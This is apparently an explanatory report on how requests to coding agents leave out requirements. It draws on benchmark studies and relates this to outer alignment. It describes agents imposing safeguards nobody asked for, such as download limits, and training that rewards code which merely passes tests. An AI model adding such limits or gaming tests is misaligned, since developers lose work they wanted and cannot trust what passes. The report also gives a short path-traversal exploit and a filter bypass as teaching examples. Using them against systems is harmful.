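# Unstated software requirements and unstated human values: what coding agents show about outer alignment

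## What a request to a coding agent leaves out

A coding agent is an AI system that reads a software project's code, edits its files and runs commands to carry out a request in ordinary language. Claude Code, OpenAI Codex and GitHub Copilot are widely used examples. A developer at a firm that bills its customers online might type, "add an endpoint that lets a user download an invoice by file name". An endpoint is a server address that receives requests from a web page or app and answers them. This one should take a file name and return the invoice with that name.

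A few lines of code satisfy those words. They take the file name from the incoming request, add it to the path of the folder where the firm keeps its invoices, read the file into memory and send it off. A customer who asks for `invoice-1042.pdf` gets it. Most developers would still reject the work if they looked closely, because they would also insist on the following:

- Users see only their own invoices. The code above sends any invoice to anyone who knows or guesses its name.
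- A crafted file name cannot reach other files. In a file path, two dots and a slash mean "go up one folder", so a name such as `../../settings.txt` leads out of the invoice folder and may fetch a file full of passwords.
- The server copes with large files. If it loads a huge scan into memory for each of fifty customers at once, it may run out; sending the file in small pieces avoids this.
- The new code reuses the existing storage module, the part of the project that already handles reading and writing files. A second route to the same files gives the team two places to maintain.
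- No other endpoint changes.

Each of these is an unstated requirement, something the requester would hold the work to but did not put in the request. Such requirements are of different kinds, and an agent can infer some from the surrounding code more easily than others.

### Repositories, pull requests and tests

A repository holds all the files of a software project and a record of every change to them. Even a modest one has a lot of code. In *Beyond the Prompt*, Qiao, Haque and Hundhausen (2026) watched ten experienced developers use a coding agent on a golf application with roughly 67,000 lines of code in 363 files. An agent working in a repository can inspect files, plan a change, edit several components, execute commands and run tests. The developer who asks for an invoice endpoint relies on the agent to find the storage module among all the files.

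A finished change often goes into a pull request, a proposal to merge edits into the project's main version. Reviewers see every line that the edits add or remove, and can comment, ask for corrections or refuse the change. This is often the last point at which a person could notice that the change does not meet an unstated requirement.

An automated test is a short program that runs the code and compares the result with the expected one. A test for the invoice endpoint might fetch `invoice-1042.pdf` and check that the right file comes back. The careless version above would pass. A test covers only what its author thought to check, and someone who forgot to mention other customers' invoices in the request may well forget them in the tests too.

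Passing tests is also weak evidence that anyone has read the code. One participant in the study by Qiao and colleagues passed 112 of 136 tests, more than most of the group, but scored zero when asked to explain the solution: "No understanding; I didn't really look at any files." This was one participant out of ten, but the case shows how a working feature can reach a project without a person checking for what it lacks.

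Researchers often measure how agents handle unstated requirements with hidden tests, which are automated checks of the agent's code that the agent has not seen. *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (2026) describes the usual setup for security, in which the agent receives a functional task with no security requirements and the benchmark then scores its code with security tests. The paper points out that a poor score in this setup partly reflects missing information, because the agent has to guess which security properties apply and which of them the tests will check.

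### How sparse real requests are

The invoice request is invented, but real requests are typically as brief. *RealSWE* (Kim, Gwon and colleagues, 2026) took the first request from each of more than 6,000 real sessions between developers and coding agents in a public collection, and kept the 718 that asked for software work. A language model then sorted the contents of each request into categories modelled on the standard forms for reporting bugs and proposing features on GitHub. In 88% of the requests, the developer only stated the problem or the wanted feature, at most with minor extras such as a link or a date. Only 7% of the tasks in two widely used benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro, included so little information.

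Kim and colleagues rewrote 381 benchmark tasks to resemble real requests, and seven models solved on average 6.4 percentage points fewer of the rewritten tasks than of the originals. Adding a description of the desired behaviour back to bug reports raised the success rate by about 8 points. The seven models did not include the largest ones from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, so the drop may be a different size for those. More important for this report, the categories cover symptoms, desired behaviour, motivation and the like, but there is no separate category for security, speed or maintainability. The 88% figure therefore shows that requests are sparse, but not how many omit a security requirement.

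Developers add to their first request as they see what the agent produces. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) analysed 20,574 real sessions and collected 16,118 episodes in which a developer visibly corrected the agent or objected to its work. In 26.95% of the episodes, the agent had misunderstood what the developer wanted, and the researchers traced 44.10% of those cases to a gap in the instruction. One agent, for example, built pagination as a page that loads more items as the user scrolls, when the developer wanted separate pages to click through. The split by cause is approximate because a language model assigned the labels, and its cause labels matched those of human experts in 72% of a sample.

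These figures include an episode only if the developer objected in the conversation, so they can miss flaws like the one in the invoice endpoint. The wrong kind of pagination is easy to see, but an endpoint that returns other people's invoices looks finished, and a developer who never tries requesting someone else's invoice won't know to object.

Many projects put their lasting requirements in context files, such as `AGENTS.md` or `CLAUDE.md`, which agents read at the start of a session. Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Agent READMEs*, gathered 2,303 of these files and labelled the contents of a sample of 332 by hand. Testing instructions appeared in 75.9% of the sample, implementation details (including code style) in 70.8%, and system architecture in 68.1%. Security appeared in 14.8% and performance in 14.5%.

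The paper concludes that developers rarely specify non-functional requirements, which is a little too broad. It found maintenance guidelines in 44.6% of the files, and rules on code style also help with maintenance. For the invoice endpoint, a typical context file might well help the agent find the storage module, but it would probably not mention crafted file names.

### Functional and non-functional requirements

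Engineers commonly divide requirements into two classes. A functional requirement concerns what a system does, such as returning the invoice with a given name. A non-functional requirement concerns how well or in what manner the system does it, such as its security, speed and maintainability. *Controlled Natural Language for Requirements Specification* (2026), a literature review, still uses this division. Professionals use it too. IREB, which certifies practitioners, defines a non-functional requirement in its *Glossary of Requirements Engineering Terminology* as a quality requirement or a constraint.

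The boundary between functional and non-functional requirements is too unsettled to support the conclusion that developers state the first kind and leave out the second. In *On Non-Functional Requirements* (2007), Martin Glinz compared definitions from textbooks, standards and the web and found no agreement on what "non-functional requirement" covered. Some definitions included constraints, others excluded them, and some treated performance as a separate category.

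Glinz also found that rewording a requirement can change its class. A requirement that a system prevent unauthorised access to customer data is non-functional under every definition he collected. If an engineer rewrites it to say that the database grants access only to users authorised by user name and password, it becomes functional, though it is still about security. Similarly, "Nobody can read another customer's invoices" sounds like a quality of the system, while "The endpoint compares the owner of the invoice with the logged-in user and refuses the request if they differ" describes a function.

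Glinz's solution is to classify a requirement by the concern behind it. A requirement is functional if the concern is the system's behaviour or data, a performance requirement if it is timing, speed or volume, and a quality requirement if it is a particular quality such as security. Any other restriction on the solution is a constraint. This approach suits unstated requirements rather well, although Glinz did not have them in mind. They have no wording to classify, but the concerns behind them, such as a developer's concern for customers' privacy, exist whether or not anyone writes them down.

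Eckhardt, Vogelsang and Méndez Fernández (2016) tested part of this criticism in *Are "Non-functional" Requirements really Non-functional?*, using 530 requirements that five companies had labelled as non-functional or as a quality. Three quarters described how the system behaves, such as reacting to every input within ten milliseconds. The rest concerned how engineers build or represent it, such as writing the program in Java. Many requirements called "non-functional" can therefore be handled like ordinary functional ones, including by testing. However, these requirements had all been written down, and unwritten ones may be vaguer.

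Engineers often turn to ISO/IEC 25010, an international standard, for a list of software qualities. The current edition is the second, ISO/IEC's *Systems and software engineering* (2023), which replaced the 2011 edition. A draft companion standard, ISO/IEC (2026), still refers to it. The 2023 edition has nine characteristics, which arc42's online guide, *ISO/IEC 25010*, lists and defines: functional suitability, performance efficiency, compatibility, interaction capability, reliability, security, maintainability, flexibility and safety. Safety is new in this edition, and interaction capability and flexibility replaced usability and portability.

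The standard defines functional suitability as a product's capability to provide functions that meet the "stated and implied needs" of its intended users. Engineers had thus accepted, well before coding agents, that a product can do exactly what was requested and still fall short. The five needs in the invoice example fit the two schemes roughly as follows.

| Unstated requirement | Kind of concern, after Glinz | ISO/IEC 25010 characteristic | What a test could observe |
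|---|---|---|---|
| Users see only their own invoices | Quality | Security | The server refuses a request from the wrong user |
| A crafted file name cannot reach other files | Quality | Security | The server refuses a name that leads out of the folder |
| The server copes with large files | Performance | Performance efficiency | Memory use stays low during a large download |
| The new code reuses the storage module | Constraint | Maintainability | Very little, since the download works either way |
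| No other endpoint changes | Constraint | No close match | The tests of the other endpoints still pass, if they exist |

The last row doesn't fit the standard well because the standard describes a finished product, while the developer's demand is about what the agent changes in the product. AI safety researchers would call a violation of that demand a side effect.

### Outer alignment and the claim at issue

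In AI safety research, the problem of closing the gap between what people specify and what they want is called outer alignment. Developers of a machine learning system choose a measurable objective, and a learning algorithm adjusts the system until it scores well on that objective. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) calls this the base objective and defines outer alignment as the problem of eliminating the gap between it and the goal the programmers intended. Training may also yield a system that itself searches for actions that score well on an objective of its own, the mesa-objective. Inner alignment is the problem of eliminating the gap between the mesa-objective and the base objective. In the paper's example, a system trained to reach the doors in mazes where every door happens to be red may learn to head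 for red things, and then go to the wrong place in a maze with blue doors. The objective, "reach a door", was correct, so the failure is one of inner alignment. If the programmers had rewarded the system for reaching red things when they wanted it to reach doors, the failure would have been one of outer alignment.

Coding agents can have an outer alignment problem in this sense. Tang and colleagues note that some training methods reward a model when its code passes tests. If the tests check only that the invoice arrives, an endpoint that doesn't check who owns the invoice earns full reward, so training does not favor one that does.

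The broader claim is that an AI objective leaves out human values in the same way that a request to a coding agent leaves out software requirements. In each case people put a small part of what they care about into a form that a machine can act on, and the machine's work then puts the rest at risk. The invoice request covers downloading and omits privacy. An instruction to a far more capable system to raise a company's profits would omit honesty, the safety of bystanders and many other things the owners would not knowingly give up. If the comparison is sound, coding agents supply many cases in which an observer can name the omitted item and check whether the agent provided it, which is much harder to do for human values in general.

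Comparing a request to a training objective needs some care, because Hubinger and colleagues define outer alignment for the objective, and a request goes to a system that has already been trained. The learning algorithm has only the objective to guide it, but a trained agent has also learned from a great deal of code and writing about code, quite possibly including warnings about crafted file names. A request can therefore leave out nearly everything and still do no harm if the agent fills in the rest.

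The available evidence also doesn't cover values. Tang and colleagues studied only what developers instructed and intended, and excluded preferences, desires, interests and values because they could not judge these reliably from chat logs. An engineer can write out the missing requirements for an invoice endpoint in five lines, but it is much more doubtful that anyone could do the same for what people value.

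## Kinds of unstated requirement, and which can be inferred

An agent can infer an unstated requirement only if something it can access points to it. For the invoice endpoint, published security advice covers crafted file names, and the repository contains the storage module. But if the firm's owner wants downloads switched off during the yearly audit and has told nobody, the agent can't infer that from the request, the code or the security literature.

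A fair standard for a coding agent is an experienced programmer who is new to the project and has the request and the repository but cannot ask questions. An agent falls short if it misses a requirement that this programmer would have met. If the programmer could only have guessed the requirement, missing it is poor evidence of a defect in the agent. Whether a requirement can be inferred depends largely on why it was left unstated.

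### Tacit knowledge

Some requirements go unsaid because people cannot easily put them into words. The philosopher Michael Polanyi gave the best-known account of such knowledge in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), starting from the fact that "we can know more than we can tell". He observed that people can pick out a familiar face among thousands but usually cannot say how they recognise it. Developers can likewise reject a page layout at a glance and then struggle to explain what is wrong with it.

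Polanyi thought that such knowledge could sometimes be put into words. In an essay reproduced on the website *The Competitiveness of Nations*, he discusses motion studies, which break a skilled movement into its parts and can identify muscular acts that a worker had always performed but could not have named. Whether people can describe what they know therefore depends partly on how hard anyone has tried to find out.

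Requirements engineers, who work out what a software system should do, use the idea more loosely. Sawyer, Gervasi and Nuseibeh (2011), in *Unknown knowns*, apply it to knowledge that a customer has but an analyst does not receive. In their account, customers may withhold this knowledge on purpose, leave it out because they do not see its value, try to explain it and fail, or not realise they have it. The resulting request can look the same in all four cases, so an agent cannot tell from the wording alone whether asking the user would help.

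Ferrari, Spoletini and Gnesi (2016), in *Ambiguity and Tacit Knowledge in Requirements Elicitation Interviews*, give a stricter definition, based on a framework by Gervasi and colleagues. Knowledge is tacit when it matters to the project, the customer has it but cannot fully express it and says something related instead, and the analyst does not grasp it from those words. The related remark is valuable because the analyst can ask about it. For example, one customer wanted a system that reported the position of a bus. The analyst did not see why, asked, and learned that the customer wanted to be able to change to another means of transport.

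Ferrari and colleagues held 34 simulated interviews with 18 customers and collected 232 remarks that the analyst found ambiguous. When the customers were software engineers, most of the tacit knowledge revealed (59% of the ambiguous remarks) concerned requirements they had wrongly assumed the analyst understood. When the customers were experts in other fields, most of it (61%) concerned their field. One of the researchers played the analyst and the team judged its own material, so the percentages are only illustrative, as the paper acknowledges. The results suggest that programmers talking to each other may leave out quite a lot because they think it is obvious.

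Questions help only when the analyst notices that something is unclear. Ferrari and colleagues found cases where the analyst misunderstood the customer in a way that fitted everything else the customer had said. The analyst cannot discover such a mistake during the interview unless a later remark exposes it. The agent that built endless scrolling for a developer who wanted separate pages made this kind of mistake, and only the developer's objection corrected it.

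### Six reasons a requirement goes unsaid

The work on tacit knowledge mostly concerns what customers know. An agent also has to deal with requirements that nobody needs to mention, that the user has never heard of, or that do not yet exist. For the invoice endpoint, the reasons for silence and the stranger's prospects are roughly these:

| Why it goes unsaid | Example | Could a competent stranger infer it? |
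|---|---|---|
| Everyone in the trade assumes it | A crafted file name cannot reach other files | Yes, from the request alone |
| The repository already records it | Downloads go through the storage module | Yes, by reading the code |
| The user knows it and omits it | Customers' outside accountants need access too | Only if the code or documents hold some trace of it |
| The user does not know it but would endorse it | Servers between the firm and the customer must not keep copies of invoices | Often, if the stranger knows more about web servers than the user |
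| The user recognises it only on seeing it violated | The downloaded file has a name that customers find sensible | In part, by imitating similar features |
| The user has not decided | Former customers may or may not download old invoices | No, because there is nothing yet to infer |

Language models should do well on requirements that the whole profession takes for granted. In *The Impact of GenAI on the Future of Requirements Engineering*, Breaux and Singhal (2026) doubt that models handle tacit knowledge well, because people rarely write it down and models answer less accurately on subjects with fewer relevant documents in their training data. They did not measure this. The argument is convincing for unpublished knowledge, such as what the accountants at one firm know. It doesn't fit the requirement to guard against maliciously crafted file names, which developers leave out of requests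 but security specialists have written about at length. Here the agent is more likely to have trouble noticing that the requirement applies to the file name in this particular endpoint.

Any agent can find requirements recorded in the repository, but code is a better record of what engineers did than of why. According to *tl;dr* (2024), a paper that argues against expecting AI to take over software engineering, much of the knowledge involved in design is undocumented, difficult to recover from code, and lost when the people who hold it leave. A newcomer can see that every other download goes through the storage module and do the same without knowing the reason. Copying is not enough when a task calls for an exception, or when the repository contains both an old and a new way of doing something. The old way may well be more common, even if the team is trying to get rid of it.

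Asking users may not bring out everything they know but leave unsaid. Sporsem, Hatling and colleagues (2023), in *Knowns and Unknowns*, studied DNV, a company that inspects and certifies ships and was replacing its surveyors' software. DNV's developers had held a three-day workshop with 50 surveyors and then ran remote test sessions with the same group every two or three months. The researchers interviewed developers, managers and surveyors, and spent more than 80 hours accompanying surveyors at work. They saw surveyors rely on gut feeling and spend much of each visit talking to people on board, which a successful survey depends on. The developers did not know this, and the surveyors had made their job sound simpler and more orderly in conversation than it was.

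This was one company with one kind of expert, so less may go unsaid elsewhere. The case still helps to separate knowledge that users leave out from knowledge they recognise only when something violates it. A surveyor could easily have said how much of a visit is spent on conversation if a developer had asked. A surveyor's gut feeling about a ship is harder to draw out with questions. For requirements like that, the agent may learn more by showing the user a draft and watching what they change.

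Questions are even less useful when the user does not know the requirement. One of the customers in Ferrari and colleagues' interviews, a mechanical engineer, said that a norm obliged him to contact every seller of a component before buying it. The analyst thought this unworkable, asked for details, and found that the engineer did not know what the norm said. The analyst would have had to consult the norm itself or someone familiar with it. A well-read stranger or a well-trained agent can know such a requirement better than the user does. However, saying that a user "would endorse" a requirement is a prediction, and it can be wrong. A user who hears that intermediate servers may store the invoices might reply that the invoices are public records and that the copies save money.

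Other matters go unstated because the client has not decided them. In another interview, a physician wanted software that would reduce unnecessary referrals to dermatologists, but then complained about general practitioners who prescribed the wrong drug, which had little to do with referrals. When the analyst pointed this out, the physician hesitated for ten seconds and said the main aim was to help these doctors recognise when a skin condition might be severe. He may have wanted this all along, or he may have decided it in those ten seconds. If he decided it then, an analyst who had already built what he first asked for would not have violated any requirement. When a matter is undecided, the competent stranger does best to choose something that is easy to change and mention the choice.

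### DevIntent: hidden rules in short programming problems

Whether a stranger could infer an unstated requirement or only guess it affects how benchmark results should be read. In *DevIntent*, Haing, Vidra and Setty (2026) took 49 small Python exercises from the public collection HumanEval+ and removed some of the constraints from each description. For each exercise, they wrote one visible test that a program written from the shortened description alone could pass, and turned each removed constraint into a hidden test. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 then each wrote five solutions to every problem.

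Their Intent Violation Rate is the share of solutions passing the visible test that fail at least one hidden test, calculated for each problem and then averaged. Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed the visible test 94.3% of the time and had a violation rate of 54.5%. GPT-4.1 passed it 92.7% of the time and had a violation rate of 63.5%. With so few problems, the margins of error on the violation rates are wide (40.4% to 68.1% for Sonnet 4.6, 50.0% to 76.5% for GPT-4.1), so the results do not show that either model is better.

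The individual problems do not support the conclusion that the models disregard what developers want more than half the time. One shortened description reads "Return the unique elements in a list", and the hidden constraint is that the elements must be in ascending order. Every solution that passed the visible test failed the hidden one. A competent stranger might have thought of sorting, because predictable output is often convenient, but keeping the elements in order of first appearance is just as reasonable. The stranger could not choose between the two from the description alone, though in a real project the code that uses the list might settle the matter.

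Another problem asks for a function that swaps upper and lower case and leaves other characters unchanged. The hidden constraint is that a string without letters must be returned reversed, so `1234` becomes `4321`. No programming convention implies this rule, and the description suggests that a string of digits should stay as it is. A model that fails to reverse `1234` did not know the rule, and a human programmer would not have known it either. A third problem requires an ascending sort when the sum of the first and last numbers is odd and a descending sort when it is even, but the shortened description mentions only sorting.

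Passing a hidden test can also say little about a model's ability to infer intent. Both models always returned the prime factors of a number in ascending order, as a hidden constraint required, but they did not need to work out what the developer wanted because the usual method finds the smallest factors first. Since HumanEval+ is public, a model could also meet an unguessable rule by remembering the original exercise, which would lower its violation rate without improving its ability to infer intent.

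The results for individual problems cluster at the extremes. Claude Sonnet 4.6 violated a hidden constraint in every qualifying solution on 25 of the 47 problems that counted for it, and in none on 20. GPT-4.1 also violated constraints every time on the same 25 problems. Haing and colleagues take the clustering as evidence that the violations are systematic rather than random, which seems right. One plausible cause is that both models adopt a natural reading of these descriptions that leaves out the hidden rule. Giving human programmers the same descriptions would show how many of the rules could be inferred, but the researchers did not do this. They checked that the reference solutions pass every test, so a programmer who knows the rules can satisfy them.

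The violation rate therefore measures how far a model's default reading of a short description departs from one person's fuller specification. Haing and colleagues largely accept this. They write that a single annotator's judgement defines intent in the benchmark, and offer the rate as a relative diagnostic. Their instructions also told the models to return only the function, with no explanation, so a model that kept the list in its original order could not add a note saying so, as a competent stranger probably would have.

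### Implicit Intelligence: constraints that an agent could discover

In *Implicit Intelligence*, Sirdeshmukh and Wetter (2026) designed 205 scenarios to exclude requirements that an agent could not guess. The scenarios concern an iPhone assistant rather than a coding agent. In a typical one, the user asks the assistant to delete old documents to free up space, and would expect it to spare active projects and files without a backup. The other scenarios involve privacy, accessibility, and goals that the assistant can work out from circumstances such as the time or a calendar entry. Two experts reviewed each scenario and had to agree that an agent could discover the requirement without tricks and that people other than the scenario's author would share the expectation.

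A language model simulates the phone, using a written description of the phone's state and of what each action does. The agent sees the request and the apps and settings it can use, but not the hidden rules. A second model then checks the agent's actions and the phone's final state against a list of criteria, and the agent passes only if it meets all of them.

GPT-5.2-pro did best of the 16 models, passing 48.3% of the scenarios. Claude Opus 4.5 passed 39.5%, and the weakest model, Gemma 3n E4B, passed 4.9%. These rates are low partly because the pass mark is strict, as GPT-5.2-pro met an average of 72.7% of the criteria in a scenario. Developers have released stronger models since the paper appeared in February 2026.

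The 48.3% is difficult to interpret because of how Sirdeshmukh and Wetter selected scenarios. They generated each one by having a model attempt it and, if the model succeeded, adding complications until it failed or the process reached a limit. They then kept a scenario only if at least one leading model scored 70% or less on it and at least one other met every criterion. This procedure discards most of the requests that assistants already handle correctly, so the pass rate does not estimate how often a phone assistant fails its user in daily use. The rule that some model had to succeed is more helpful, because it gives reason to think that an agent could meet the requirements in each scenario, and there is no similar evidence for DevIntent's hidden rules.

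In one scenario, the user asks for help with captions during a lecture. Most agents turned on captions on the phone without checking where it was sending its output, which was an Apple TV in the lecture room with its own caption settings. Gemini 3 Flash checked and changed the settings on the Apple TV. Agents failed to make this check in 73% of the scenarios that involved such a connection. This resembles the case in which the repository records a requirement and the agent writes code without looking for it. More time to reason improved results by only about one and a half percentage points for GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, and not at all for the other models. That would fit a failure to look, although Sirdeshmukh and Wetter did not test this explanation directly.

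Sirdeshmukh and Wetter did not let the agents ask the user questions, because they wanted to reproduce assistants that run in the background. Their scenarios therefore test for requirements that a stranger could infer, and leave out those that a short question would have settled.

### Requirements that the user does not have

An agent can also make the opposite mistake and impose a requirement that the user does not have, as human developers sometimes do. DNV's new software included a chat function for discussing problems found on a ship, but the surveyors ignored it because they preferred to phone a colleague. Sporsem and colleagues report that the developers formed a picture of the surveyors from the workshop and interviews and filled in the gaps with their own logic. The chat function was a sensible guess about what people working far apart would want.

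Small differences in wording can change whether an unrequested action is welcome. In a scenario from *Implicit Intelligence*, a user with ocean sounds playing asks for fewer distractions while reading. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter expect the assistant to restore the sounds afterwards, because the request covered only the reading time. They add that if the user had just asked the assistant to disable background sounds, leaving them off would be correct. In that case, an assistant that always restored the old setting would be overruling its user.

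The benchmark may reward an imposition of this kind. In another scenario, two people want to share a pair of AirPods for a podcast. The user's phone has its sound balance set well to the right, and the assistant passes only if it centres the balance so that both people hear equally well. Across 11 models, 89% of attempts turned on the setting that sends the full sound to each earbud, but only 11% also centred the balance. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter class the rest as incomplete. Yet the balance is an accessibility setting, and someone who hears poorly in one ear may have chosen it deliberately. The scenario does not explain the setting or require the assistant to restore it later.

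A coding agent has many opportunities to do the same. For the invoice endpoint, it might limit each customer to ten downloads a minute to slow down anyone trying to guess file names. An accountant who needs a whole year's invoices would soon reach the limit. The agent might also encrypt the stored files, log every request or reject file names with accents. Each measure is defensible, but it adds code for the team to review and maintain, and a check stricter than the project expects can make an existing test fail.

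Neither benchmark has a general penalty for such additions. *Implicit Intelligence* penalizes an unrequested change only if it violates one of the scenario's criteria, and *DevIntent* penalizes an extra restriction only if it makes a test fail. Developers who chose or trained an agent on scores like these could end up with one that adds safeguards whenever it is in doubt. The agent can avoid much of the harm by mentioning what it has added. A developer who reads "downloads are limited to ten a minute" can delete the limit in seconds, but might otherwise learn of it only when a user complains.

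## Security that nobody asked for

A user may not want a safeguard such as a limit of ten downloads a minute, but there is much less doubt about basic security. A developer who asks for an invoice endpoint does not want it to let strangers read the firm's passwords. Developers seldom mention such security requirements, even in the context files they write for agents. Researchers can test for basic security without asking anyone's opinion, by attacking the finished code and seeing whether the attack works.

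*DualGauge* (Patir, Guo and colleagues, 2025) pairs 307 short programming tasks with functional tests and security tests. Each security test specifies one attack and one result that the attack must not achieve. The program may reject the malicious input, clean it or hand it to a safe library, as long as the attack fails. Patir and colleagues argue that nobody would accept these attacks succeeding in any deployment, so the verdict does not depend on one user's preferences. DevIntent's hidden rule that a string of digits must be returned reversed had no such justification.

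The argument applies to attacks, but not to every defence against them. Almost everyone objects to a leaked password file, but teams disagree about how long passwords should be.

### One vulnerability in the invoice endpoint

Suppose the firm stores its invoices in the folder `/srv/billing/data/invoices`, and the agent writes the core of the endpoint in two lines of Python:

```python
path = "/srv/billing/data/invoices/" + name
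return open(path, "rb").read()
```

When a customer asks for `invoice-1042.pdf`, the code adds the name to the end of the folder's path and reads the file. An attacker can ask for `../../settings.txt` instead, which produces the path `/srv/billing/data/invoices/../../settings.txt`. That path leads up from `invoices` to `data` and then to `billing`, so the server opens `/srv/billing/settings.txt` and sends it, including any passwords. This flaw, path traversal, is number 22 in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue of software weaknesses.

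An agent that thinks of the problem can still get the defence wrong. It might delete every `../` from the file name. The attacker can then send `....//....//settings.txt`. Deleting `../` from the middle of each `....//` leaves `../`, so the attack still works. A sound check works out the final path and refuses the request unless that path lies inside the invoice folder.

Patir and colleagues found many such half-finished defences when they examined a sample of failures by hand. In nine of the ten failures that involved checking input, the code already had a guard, such as a length limit or a list of forbidden patterns, but the guard did not stop the attack in the test. Path and file access was one of the weakest categories for the ten models they compared.

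A test that only fetches a genuine invoice does not expose the flaw, and even a test that sends a malicious name can miss it. Patir and colleagues describe two programs that both return nothing when they receive such a name. One rejected the name, while the other tried to open the file and would presumably have returned it if it had existed. To tell them apart, the researchers had a language model read a record of what each program did. The model's verdicts agreed well with human labels overall, but less well on small sets of attacks that inject code or database commands.

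### SusVibes: requests built from past security fixes

Short exercises cannot show how agents handle security in a large project. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, built a benchmark for that purpose, SusVibes, from mistakes that human programmers had already made. ("Vibe coding" means describing software to an agent and barely reviewing the code.) They constructed the tasks as follows:

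1. They collected more than 20,000 records of security fixes in open-source projects and kept about 450 from Python projects in which the developers had changed the tests along with the code.
2. For each fix, they went back to the version just before it, which still had the flaw, and had an agent delete the feature that contained the flaw.
3. A second agent wrote a request for the missing feature in the style of an ordinary GitHub issue. Its instructions were to describe what the feature should achieve and not to mention security.
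4. A third agent compared the request with the secure version of the code and looked for lines that the request did not call for, even by reasonable inference. If it found any, the researchers deleted a larger part of the code and started again with a new request.

The project's existing tests then served as functional tests, and the tests the developers had added with the fix served as security tests. Zhao and colleagues kept a task only if the flawed version passed the functional tests and failed the security tests, and the fixed version passed both. Five engineers checked that the security tests would accept secure solutions that differed from the original fix, and rewrote any tests that would not. This left 186 tasks, in projects that average 236,000 lines of code.

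Some of the missing requirements are easy to infer. One task asks the agent to restore the part of a web library that loads a user's login session. Each session has a maximum age. The agent's code stored the maximum age and read the session's start time but never compared the two, so a stolen session would have worked indefinitely. A competent programmer who didn't know the project should still see that the code needs to enforce the maximum age.

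In a harder task, the agent had to write the function that checks a password at login in Django, a widely used web framework. Its version returned immediately if the account had no usable password. The server therefore answered measurably sooner for those accounts than for user names that did not exist, which gave attackers a way to discover which names exist. The secure version runs a fake check that takes the same time. An experienced programmer who is not a security specialist might well miss this flaw, as the original Django developers did.

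Zhao and colleagues tested twelve combinations of a model and an agent framework, the software that lets a model read files and run commands. The research framework SWE-agent with Claude 4 Sonnet produced the most working solutions. Of its solutions, 57.0% passed the functional tests but only 11.8% also passed the security tests, so almost four in five of its working solutions were insecure. Across the twelve combinations, the share of solutions that passed both kinds of test ranged from 3.8% to 12.9%.

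These figures do not estimate how often agents write insecure code in everyday work. Every task comes from a place where a human programmer made a mistake, so the benchmark contains only features that are easy to get wrong. The original programmers would necessarily score zero, and Zhao and colleagues did not have other people try the tasks. Only a study of deployed applications written by agents could show how many such flaws reach the public.

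The agents also had slightly more help than the wording of the requests suggests, because every run included a general instruction to follow best security practices and avoid common vulnerabilities. Without that instruction, the 11.8% score might have been lower.

### Results for models of 2026

Zhao and colleagues' models all date from 2025. Endor Labs, which sells software security tools, has since run the SusVibes tasks with commercial agents and newer models. In April 2026, the agent Cursor with GPT-5.5 had the highest security score in its *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark*, with working solutions to 84.9% of the tasks and secure ones to 24.0%. Codex with the same model reached 62.6% and 22.4%. If Endor Labs defines these scores as SusVibes does, about 28% of Cursor's working solutions were secure, compared with 21% for SWE-agent with Claude 4 Sonnet. Agents had become much better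 at building the requested feature but only somewhat better at building it securely.

Small differences on this leaderboard mean little. Endor Labs' *Agent Security League* repeated 20 tasks ten times and found that the secure score had a standard deviation of about 3.4 percentage points between runs, which is more than the gap between Cursor and Codex.

A more serious problem is that the tasks come from public projects whose fixes are also public, so a model may have seen the answer during training. The audit in Endor Labs' *Recall, Not Reasoning* found that agents had sometimes reproduced a past fix from memory or found traces of it in the workspace, and that there were scoring errors in both directions. After correcting the scores, the company still ranked Cursor with GPT-5.5 first for security, and the gap between working and secure solutions remained. Endor Labs profits from the belief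 that agents write insecure code, but remembered fixes would make the agents look better than they are.

The company now excludes tasks that a model might solve from memory, so percentages from before and after the change are not comparable. Under the new rules, Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest score for both working and secure solutions, according to Endor Labs' *Fable 5.1 Takes the Top Spot*. Endor Labs' *Is AI Coding Safe?* quotes older figures for SWE-agent with Claude 4 Sonnet, 61% and 10.5%, from an earlier version of SusVibes.

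### Holding the model fixed and stating the requirement

A low secure score can result from two different failures. In a capability failure, the agent could not have met the requirement even if someone had stated it, so the remedy is a better model. In a specification failure, the agent could have met the requirement, but nobody stated it and the agent did not infer it. The remedy is then a better request or an agent that is better at working out what the user wants.

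A researcher can separate failures of specification from failures of capability by stating the requirement and keeping the model, task and tests the same. If the agent then meets the requirement, the earlier failure was one of specification. If it still fails, it may well lack the capability, though the requirement may have been stated too vaguely or the test may reject a correct solution.

*BaxBench* (2025) makes this comparison on 392 tasks, made up of 28 small server applications that are each to be written in 14 frameworks. The model receives a formal description of the application's endpoints. The benchmark runs the resulting server, tests its functions and then attacks it. In one scenario the server is a calculator that should answer `3 + 4 - 2` with 5. One exploit sends a command instead of a sum, to see whether the server executes it. Another sends `10**10**10`, a number with ten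 billion digits, which can tie up a server that tries to compute it.

BaxBench has three versions of each prompt. The first does not mention security, the second adds a general reminder to follow best practices, and the third names the weaknesses that apply to the scenario and tells the model how to avoid them. BaxBench calls the third version an "oracle" because no ordinary developer would know all the weaknesses in advance. Its results give an estimate of the most that prompting alone could achieve.

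The published results for Claude Opus 4.5, which Pedro Farinha collected for *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution*, show how much the prompt's wording matters. Without a reminder, 86.2% of the solutions worked and 56.1% were both working and secure, so 30.1% worked but could be exploited. The share that was both working and secure rose to 66.1% with the general reminder and to 68.6% with the oracle prompt.

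The general reminder achieved most of the oracle's gain without any information about the application, so the model must already have had much of the knowledge it needed and the ability to apply it. The improvement counts as repairing a specification failure, but the only missing information was that security mattered here. The oracle's extra detail reduced insecure solutions further, to 12.3% of the total. Some of that reduction came from solutions that no longer worked, as the share of working solutions fell to 80.9%.

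### Farinha's experiments

Farinha tested a more realistic way of stating requirements, in which someone supplies a general list without knowing what the tests will check. He had written an open-source manual of security requirements and turned it into a database. The entries are short names such as "generic messages to the client", without code. A tool selects families of requirements by matching them to words in the task description. Farinha finalized the database and the tool before he used either benchmark.

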